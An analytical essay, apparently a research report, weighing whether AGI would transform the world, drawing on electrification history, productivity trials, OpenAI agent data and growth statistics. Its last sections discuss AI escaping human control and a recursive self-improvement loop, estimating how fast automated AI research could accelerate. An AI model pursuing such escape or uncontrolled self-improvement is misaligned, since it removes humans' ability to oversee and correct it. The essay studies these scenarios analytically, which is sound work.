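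Engineers then tried dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The biggest change came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (2003) describe its benefits in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, so materials moved through the plant faster. Factories could have a single storey, and their walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

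Electric motors spread slowly. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), they provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The table combines his figure with those of Devine and of David and Wright. The productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Share of factory drive from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
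|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 87% in the 40 years to 1919 and by another 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved over those 40 years, then rose by half in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up that decade in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

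David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when utilities were building large power stations and regional networks. The change was partly political, because the utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built new plants designed for electricity.

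The surge had other causes besides electrification. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the decade was exceptional because these changes coincided with the new factories.

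The case is good evidence that a technology's largest gains can depend on redesigning the work around it. It is weaker evidence that AGI's largest gains would take 40 years, since much of that delay came from waiting for electricity to become cheap and for old buildings to become worth replacing.

### Computers and the long-run growth rate

The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s even though firms were buying more computers. The economist Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric generators. The gains from computers came later. American productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to the research group EIG.

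That boom lasted only about a decade. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innovations that raise growth only until most people have adopted them from two kinds with longer-lasting effects: general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, and inventions that improve the process of inventing. AGI would presumably be both. But computers are usually classed as a general-purpose technology too, so the label does not guarantee decades of faster growth.

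The longer record gives even less reason to expect a sharp rise in growth. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, through electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. None of them lastingly changed the trend. David and Wright report that even during the productivity surge of the 1920s, total factor productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by only 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

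Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, the steady growth rate hides their effects. Suppose growth would have fallen to 1% a year without a certain technology, but the technology kept it at 2%. After a century, people would be about 2.7 times richer than they would otherwise have been, even though the growth rate had not changed. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity. But the possibility makes a steady growth rate poor evidence that a technology had little effect.

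Growth also doesn't have to be fast to transform the world if it lasts long enough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that growth during the industrial revolution averaged below 3% a year and was remarkable for how many decades it continued. By Muehlhauser's figures, world output per person rose 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, which is only about 1.8% a year. An AGI could therefore meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI without ever causing explosive growth.

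### Slow effects and small effects

The early years of the industrial revolution show that slow effects can be very large. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's gains came only after 1830. James Watt had patented his improved steam engine some 60 years earlier. Before 1830, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity by much.

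Even so, Muehlhauser suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may already have been nearly certain by 1810. If he and Crafts are both right, an economist who measured steam's contribution in 1810 would have found little, just as the transformation was becoming unavoidable. Muehlhauser saw a decent chance that AI developments within a few decades would lock in a change on that scale.

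On this reading, the implication claim could still hold even if firms, schools and governments took most of a century to reorganise around AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* is right that AGI would then cause no sudden shock, but the implication claim doesn't predict one. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't imply AI is continuous with past technologies.

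Muehlhauser's suggestion is hard to verify because nobody can rerun history from 1810 to see whether industrialisation would have continued. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea behind it as applied to AI. They argue that AGI's long-term effects depend on what people do to complement it and are "not a property of AGI itself". This is a stronger objection than the lag, because if the benefits of AGI depend on reforms that people might never make, AGI could fail to transform the world however long we wait.

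AGI would permanently fail to be transformative only if the obstacles to reorganising lasted in most of the important industries of nearly every country. Some obstacles have lasted a long time, as in air traffic control. Others disappear without reform, as old factories did when it became worthwhile to replace them. A country that reorganised would also give its competitors a reason to copy it. Permanent failure is possible, but a long delay seems much more likely.

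Whether AGI's effects would be small depends mostly on how much it would eventually raise growth. The table shows how long income would take, at different growth rates, to change as much as it did between 1800 and 2000. The last column allows for the growth that would probably have happened without AGI.

| Growth in income per person after AGI | Years until people are 33 times richer than today | Years until they are 33 times richer than with 2% growth |
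|---|---|---|
| 2% | 177 | never |
| 3% | 118 | 358 |
| 5% | 72 | 121 |
| 10% | 37 | 46 |
| 30% | 13 | 14 |

A 40-year delay would add 40 years to each figure in the last column. It would add less to the other column, because incomes would presumably keep growing at about 2% a year in the meantime. The delay would make little difference to the conclusion at 10% growth, since the whole process would still take less than a century. But if AGI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, people would need more than three centuries to become 33 times richer than they would have been without it. Income is only one measure of transformation, but by that measure an extra percentage point of growth would fall well short of the industrial revolution for centuries.

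The steadiness of American growth is therefore a better argument against the implication claim than the slowness of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor answer "Maybe" to whether AGI could eventually bring growth of 10% a year, but say it is unclear how. They note that such accelerations have been very rare and that the internet barely affected GDP. Accelerating growth also requires removing bottlenecks, which they think AI will often fail to do. Earlier technologies have already captured much of the gain available in the parts of a job that AI can do, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the remaining bottlenecks in place.

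### How similar AGI is to electricity

Even David, who popularised the comparison between computers and electricity, warned in an earlier version of his argument (David, 1989) that the comparison has many limitations if taken too literally. Extending it to AGI needs more caution, because AGI could do things that no earlier technology could.

Electric motors could not redesign factories, so engineers had to invent unit drive, managers had to experiment with layouts, and somebody had to train the workers. Most of this is intellectual work, so AGI could do it by definition. It could study how a firm operates, write software to connect the firm's systems and teach the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) goes further and argues that there is no good reason to think any particular thing a person can do is beyond AI, including managing other AIs. If so, AGI would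 remove one of the main causes of past delays, the years people took to learn how to use a new technology.

AGI would do less about the other causes. It would not make scrapping a working factory profitable, and utilities would still need time to build power stations for its data centres. Office work may be easier to change than factory work, because AGI could use a firm's existing computers and files. Offices have no obvious equivalent of an iron shaft bolted to the ceiling, though old software and long contracts may slow change in a similar way.

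Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers that let firms skip careful testing and integration. Their reasons seem strongest for AI that falls short of AGI. One of their examples is a much better version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, that might meet some definitions of AGI but could not learn new skills from experience without retraining. A human employee picks up a firm's unwritten knowledge on the job, and most people learn to drive in well under a year. An AGI that learned as well as people do could presumably do the same. Firms and regulators would still want proof that it was reliable, but the two decades that self-driving cars needed would be a poor guide to how long that would take.

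Narayanan and Kapoor reply most directly in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that someone is accountable for, and they argue that AI mainly speeds up the doing. In one study they cite, AI agents increased the code developers wrote eightfold but the software they released by only 30%. They expect people to keep deciding and delivering even as AI improves. In their view, once AI can make a certain decision for everyone, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones.

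This may describe the next several years well, but it is less convincing for AGI, which could make the harder decisions too. Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument is that societies can choose, through norms, law and policy, to keep people responsible for what AI produces, even if the technical barriers disappear. That choice would slow AGI and might limit its effects, but it would not show that AGI lacked the ability to transform the world. Many countries would also have to keep making the same choice while their competitors had reasons to abandon it.

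Earlier machines also replaced only certain kinds of work. Steam engines replaced physical labor and computers replaced calculation, and the people they displaced moved to work that machines couldn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation has eliminated only one, the elevator operator. They expect this pattern to continue. As machines make some tasks cheap, those tasks lose value, and people switch to others that may not exist yet. The work that counts as economically valuable therefore keeps changing, and so does the standard AGI has to meet under definitions such as OpenAI's.

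AGI as usually defined could also do the new intellectual tasks. People could still move into physical work, or into jobs where customers or the law insist on a person, but they could no longer count on finding intellectual work that machines can't do. No technology behind the steady 2% growth rate had this effect. The record shows what happens when machines take over part of human work, so it is much weaker evidence about a machine that could do all intellectual work.

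The normal-technology view may also allow for more change than its name suggests. In a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicted that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He compared this "near-total redefinition of work" to the industrial revolution. If work changed that much, there would be a strong case for calling AGI transformative in Karnofsky's sense, even if incomes grew no faster than before.

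Growth has also accelerated before, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Muehlhauser estimates that world output per person grew by well under 0.1% a year on average from ancient times to 1800, then by at least 1.2% a year in the 19th century and about 2.3% in the 20th. Anyone who extrapolated from the centuries before 1750 would have expected almost no growth. A steady rate over 145 years in one country therefore does not rule out another change.

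This is only one clear acceleration, since the agricultural revolution mostly happened before written records. It shows that a large rise in growth is possible, but not how likely AGI would be to cause one. The normal-technology argument has a similar limit. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what would follow the world of advanced AI they describe, and compare predicting it to forecasting computers at the start of the industrial revolution. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself.

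## What trials and statistics of present AI systems show

Today's AI systems are a partial test of whether capable AI has large effects. They have solved problems that no person had solved, and more than a billion people use them, but their measured effect on the economy is still small. Either the systems lack abilities that ordinary work requires, or people have been slow to use the abilities the systems already have. AGI would by definition have the missing abilities, but that alone would not make firms adopt it. Small effects today are therefore weaker evidence about AGI if missing abilities explain them than if slow adoption does.

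### What the strongest models can do

In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that several independent programs had accepted the proof, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. A preliminary version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins meant to attach to five targets linked to cancer and immune disorders. Of the 322 designs that reached the laboratory, 35 attached as intended.

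The same generation of models is less dependable at ordinary paid work. For the Remote Labor Index, researchers gave AI agents the briefs and files from 240 real freelance projects and compared the results with work the clients had accepted. El País reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 99 projects in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 met it on 51. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

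AGI as usually defined would presumably pass both tests, so today's models are probably not AGI, even though they beat every mathematician at some mathematics. Missing abilities must then explain at least part of the gap between what these models can do and the effects they have had so far.

### Trials with software developers

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on work directly by deciding at random who may use it, or for which tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial of this kind with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers chose at random whether to allow AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

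That result is for the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so we cannot rule out from this trial alone that AI made no difference.

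METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

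A small amount of missing work could change the result a lot. Suppose a developer withholds a tenth of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and AI cuts the time for that tenth by 90%, as in the example. If AI saves 4% on the rest, the overall saving is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 13%, which is about three times the measured figure.

There are also reasons to doubt very large gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developer who seemed to gain most was 25% faster. METR also warns that developers' own reports of how much AI helps them can be quite wrong. Some developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

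*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to do the same task, speeding up a program that further trains an AI model. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

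This is strong evidence that a better model can make people much faster at a well-defined task whose result is easy to score. It doesn't show how much faster they were than people without AI, because everyone had access to some AI. It also isn't comparable with the earlier percentages, which cover many kinds of task in projects that developers knew well.

Software is such a small part of American output that a speed-up of 1.8 times for everyone who produces it would directly save less than 1% of total output. Faster programming could matter much more if it sped up research or helped automate other industries, but a trial of individual programmers can't measure those effects.

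### How the use of AI tutors affected results

Teaching is a useful comparison because the same kind of product has had opposite effects. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of students' results. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
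|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 middle schools in Tennessee | An AI tutor was available within Khan Academy, but students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, 30 instructors at a US university | Some sections of the same course had access to a tutor | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

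In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind describes the gain in its trial of a Gemini tutor as more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor probably widened the gap between them and weaker students. Google was testing its own product, and the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software rather than from the teachers who led the sessions.

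*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the clearest case of an ability that went unused. Students rarely opened the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how well it teaches. A more capable tutor would probably have achieved just as little if students had ignored it too. But a good human teacher notices when a student isn't working and intervenes, and AGI could presumably do the same if the school let it contact students and staff.

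*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a fall in grades that would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. This result is harder to interpret, but one possible explanation is that students let the tutor do thinking they needed to practise themselves. If so, making the tutor better at solving problems could lower grades further.

The trials differ in country, age group, subject, software and measure of success, so they don't prove that the way people used the tutors caused the different results. But they show that access to a capable system can have very different effects, including harmful ones. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects depend partly on the people and institutions around it. It supports less strongly their view that AGI's effects would depend on those things to the same extent, because an AGI could adapt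 its teaching when students weren't learning.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Trials usually cover short periods and systems that are out of date by the time the results appear. Companies' internal records are more current but less rigorous. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its AI agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

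Success rates differed widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis. Work that appeared finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

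Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise in the agents' success rate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers might have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. They might also have started assigning harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

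A success rate also overstates the time saved, because people have to check the work. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the person has to start again if the attempt fails. Then:

human time per task = checking time + failure rate × time to do the task

| Agent's success rate | Human time per task | Output per hour of human time (no AI = 1) |
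|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 6 |

Under these assumptions, raising the agent's success rate from 23% to 46% increases output per hour by about a third, while raising it from 79% to 100% more than doubles it. If people then trusted the agent enough to stop checking its work, the task would take no human time. Gains that are modest at today's success rates could therefore become very large as AI approaches AGI, which gives some support to Newman's view that impact rises steeply near that point. But if checking took more than about 1.4 hours, handing the task to an agent with a 46% success rate would waste time.

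When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. OpenAI sells agents and uses them at cost, so other firms may value them much less.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest. The best-known benchmark forecasts are based on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He attributes the difference to benchmarks needing tasks with a clear right answer. If he is right, AI's economic effects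 have been small so far partly because its abilities are weaker than they look, and not only because adoption is slow.

### Productivity growth and the use of AI at work

If AI were already transforming the economy, we would expect output per hour of work to grow much faster than before. In US businesses outside farming, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, and growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The table adds the revised annual figures from *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet.

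| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The Bureau published its quarterly productivity figure before the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026), so the productivity figure will probably rise too. Even so, productivity growth over the past two years has been lower than in 2024, although AI has become much more capable and more people use it. Productivity also grew faster from 1995 to 2004, during the computer boom.

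Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. They doubt that AI explains the improvement since 2019, which mostly began before generative AI spread. Even so, they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They finished most of their analysis in June.

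Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. According to Mint (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tried to remove the effect of investment and found the remaining productivity gains close to zero. This finding dates from early 2026, so it covers little or none of the past year.

The small effect on productivity is about what we would expect from how much people use AI. In late 2025, 41% of workers in the United States were using generative AI in their jobs, compared with 31% in late 2024, as Mint reports, but only about 13% of adults of working age used it daily. Workers used it for 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025, a rise of 1.6 percentage points. If AI makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, which is the range in a review of studies in real workplaces, then:

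1.6 points × 15% to 30% ≈ 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth

Mint considers this almost certainly too generous, because it assumes workers use all the time they save to produce something of equal value. Some work longer when they use AI, and some produce poor work that others have to correct.

By the same arithmetic, if workers used AI in every hour and each hour became 30% more productive, output would rise by 30% and no further. By comparison, world income per person has risen at least tenfold since the early 1800s. AI that only helps people work somewhat faster is therefore far from transformative, however widely people use it. To be transformative, AI would have to replace human hours on a large scale or help discover new technologies.

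Firms have also been slower than individuals to adopt AI. About 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at typical American firms, which found that many firms used AI but few deeply. The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains, and they expected further gains. So far, the gains seemed to come more from new products and demand than from lower costs.

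Most of these adoption figures are at least a year old and predate the models that proved the Riemann hypothesis and passed 40% on the Remote Labor Index. Use has probably grown a lot since. But firms cannot have reorganised around abilities that did not exist until this autumn, so we cannot use current statistics to predict the effects of those abilities.

### Data centres and GDP

Spending on the data centres that run AI affects economic statistics more than the use of AI does. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Annual spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5% over a similar period in the 1990s internet boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver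 remarkably resilient third quarter growth*.

GDP is the value of everything a country produces, so building a data centre adds to it even if the computers inside never make anyone more productive.

Economists disagree about how much data centres have added to growth. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates that AI spending accounted for 92%, 39% or almost none of American growth in 2025. Most of the difference comes from how economists treat imports. About three-quarters of the cost of a data centre is computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, and GDP includes only domestic production.

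Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported computers. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $25 million. If the builders would otherwise have put up a $25 million warehouse, GDP does not rise. Data centres do seem to be displacing some other construction. According to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, investment in other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025, and businesses in some areas can't find construction workers.

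Estimates of AI's effect on growth can also easily overcorrect for imports. Imported computers count as investment in GDP, so subtracting them as imports mostly cancels an addition of the same size. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back, citing analysts who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter. Growth would not have been 1.5 points higher without those imports, because investment would have been lower too.

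Once a data centre opens, it sells computing to other businesses. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and earns no more than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by roughly as much as the law firm's falls. GDP rises only if the law firm uses AI to do more or better work, or if consumers buy AI themselves. If the law firm does the same work in fewer hours, GDP stays the same but output per hour rises. So the building boom is good evidence that investors expect AI to have large effects, but very weak evidence that AI has had them.

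### Jobs that AI could do

Call centres are a good place to look for AI's early effects on jobs because the work is mostly conversation, which chatbots can handle. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment in call centres worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not show that chatbots caused it.

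A fall of about 5% in nearly three years is small for an occupation that many people expected AI to replace first. The Philippine contact-centre and business-services industry is still growing, and added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Firms may still be moving work to cheaper countries faster than chatbots are replacing it there. Lower wages also make it harder for AI to undercut human workers.

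In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. So far this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will move to other tasks as machines take over some of them, but AGI could also do the jobs these workers moved to.

There is little sign of mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects overall, with some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. The clearest sign of trouble for young workers in these sources comes from Sweden, where the share of new programming graduates from vocational colleges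 who found jobs fell from 90% to 69% in three years, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. Higher interest rates and weaker hiring in technology could explain some of that fall.

Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Restrepo's model and Anthropic's extreme scenario both predict a falling labour share, so we would expect this at the start of a transformation, but also if profits were high for other reasons. Anthropic's extreme scenario also includes high unemployment and very fast growth, which have not appeared so far.

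### Why small effects are weak evidence

Official statistics aren't designed to detect AI's effects. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles them. In the paper's main model, AI raised productivity, but this result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

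GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis added almost nothing to GDP. If someone gets good advice from a free chatbot and stops paying an adviser, GDP may even fall although the person is better off. Such gains could be large compared with half a percentage point of growth. But a change as large as the industrial revolution couldn't stay hidden for long, because it would also show up in measures such as life expectancy and extreme poverty.

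AI has also been widely used for only a short time. ChatGPT came out four years ago, whereas electric motors took about four decades to raise factory productivity sharply. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in February that studies of the whole economy mostly found little effect from AI, according to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact*. She suggested that it might be too early to see the gains, or that economy-wide change might take much longer. Realtid reports that researchers at her bank compared the present to the mid-1990s and wrote that an AI productivity boom might be clear only in hindsight.

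A rough calculation shows how little the small effects should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone gives even odds to the claim that AGI would be transformative. They think that statistics like today's had a 95% chance of appearing if the claim is false, and an 80% chance if it is true, because even transformative technologies start slowly. Then:

new probability = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

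The statistics lower the estimate by only four percentage points. Someone who had been confident that a transformation would show up in growth figures within four years of ChatGPT might use 20% instead of 80%, which would lower their estimate to about 17%. But that confidence would have been hard to justify when the systems still failed most freelance projects.

Better evidence would come from the years after AI systems pass tests of ordinary work, such as Hong's. If firms then left the systems unused, or used them widely while output per hour kept growing at about 2% a year, missing abilities would no longer explain the small effects well.

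## Arguments about research, military power and loss of control

AGI could change the world without first changing economic output, in which case the change would not show up in growth statistics. Muehlhauser used six measures to show the size of the industrial revolution, including war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Either could change sharply while incomes kept growing at their usual 2% a year. Writers who expect AGI to matter in this way usually argue that it would speed up research, give one state or group power over the rest, or escape human control. Any of these would make AGI transformative, but showing that AGI would *necessarily* be transformative requires showing that at least one of them is almost certain to happen.

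### Research done by machines

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, bases his forecasts of transformative AI on PASTA, or AI that automates science and technology. He gives at least even odds that, once such AI exists, people would soon stop being the main force in world events. Applied to AGI, the argument has four steps:

1. AGI can do the intellectual work of a scientist.
2. Developers can run a very large number of copies at once.
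3. Research therefore goes much faster.
4. Some of the resulting technologies change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The first step follows from the definition of AGI. The second depends on how much each copy costs to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the computers of a single leading AI company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate is far higher than Restrepo's calculation suggests because he assumed that AGI would need as much computation as a brain, while Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Current models already do some expert work at that cost, which gives their assumption some support, but the first AGI could be much more expensive.

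The third step is weaker, because thinking is only part of research. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supplies of specialised materials and satisfying regulators all take time. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that producing new findings isn't what limits scientific progress.

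Slow experiments limit how soon research produces results more than how many it produces. Suppose drug companies run 100 trials a year, each of which must follow patients for three years, and ten of the drugs work. AGI can't shorten the three years. But if it chose candidates well enough that 50 of them worked, the same number of trials would produce five times as many working drugs. How much AGI could improve the choice is unknown, because choosing well may depend on facts that only earlier experiments can provide.

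Some benefits of AGI might barely show up in economic output. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that discussions of AI concentrate on jobs and growth and give much less attention to health. But health gains would also have to be very large to count as transformative. By Muehlhauser's figures, even a universal cure for cancer would lengthen lives by less than a tenth as much as they have lengthened since the industrial revolution. AGI would have to make progress against most causes of death to match that gain.

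### AI that improves AI

The research argument would be stronger if AI first sped up the research that improves AI. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective workforce of AI researchers, which then produces still better systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They calculate that if AI did all the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

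The loop speeds up only if each improvement helps research more than the loss of easy ideas slows it. Economists summarise this balance with r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Time each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
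|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before (r above 1) | 4.5 years |
| The same as the one before (r equal to 1) | 10 years |
| 20% more than the one before (r below 1) | 26 years |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, far above the 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. They warn that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

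A shortage of computing power is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers with no spare computers would mostly be waiting. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the process dies out if research labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, because researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale. Training runs also take three months or more, though companies can improve an existing model in the meantime.

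Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating, with no extra people or computers, if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. By that estimate the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but they find that it has been getting stronger. The comparison is uncertain because the 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how much AI research has been automated.

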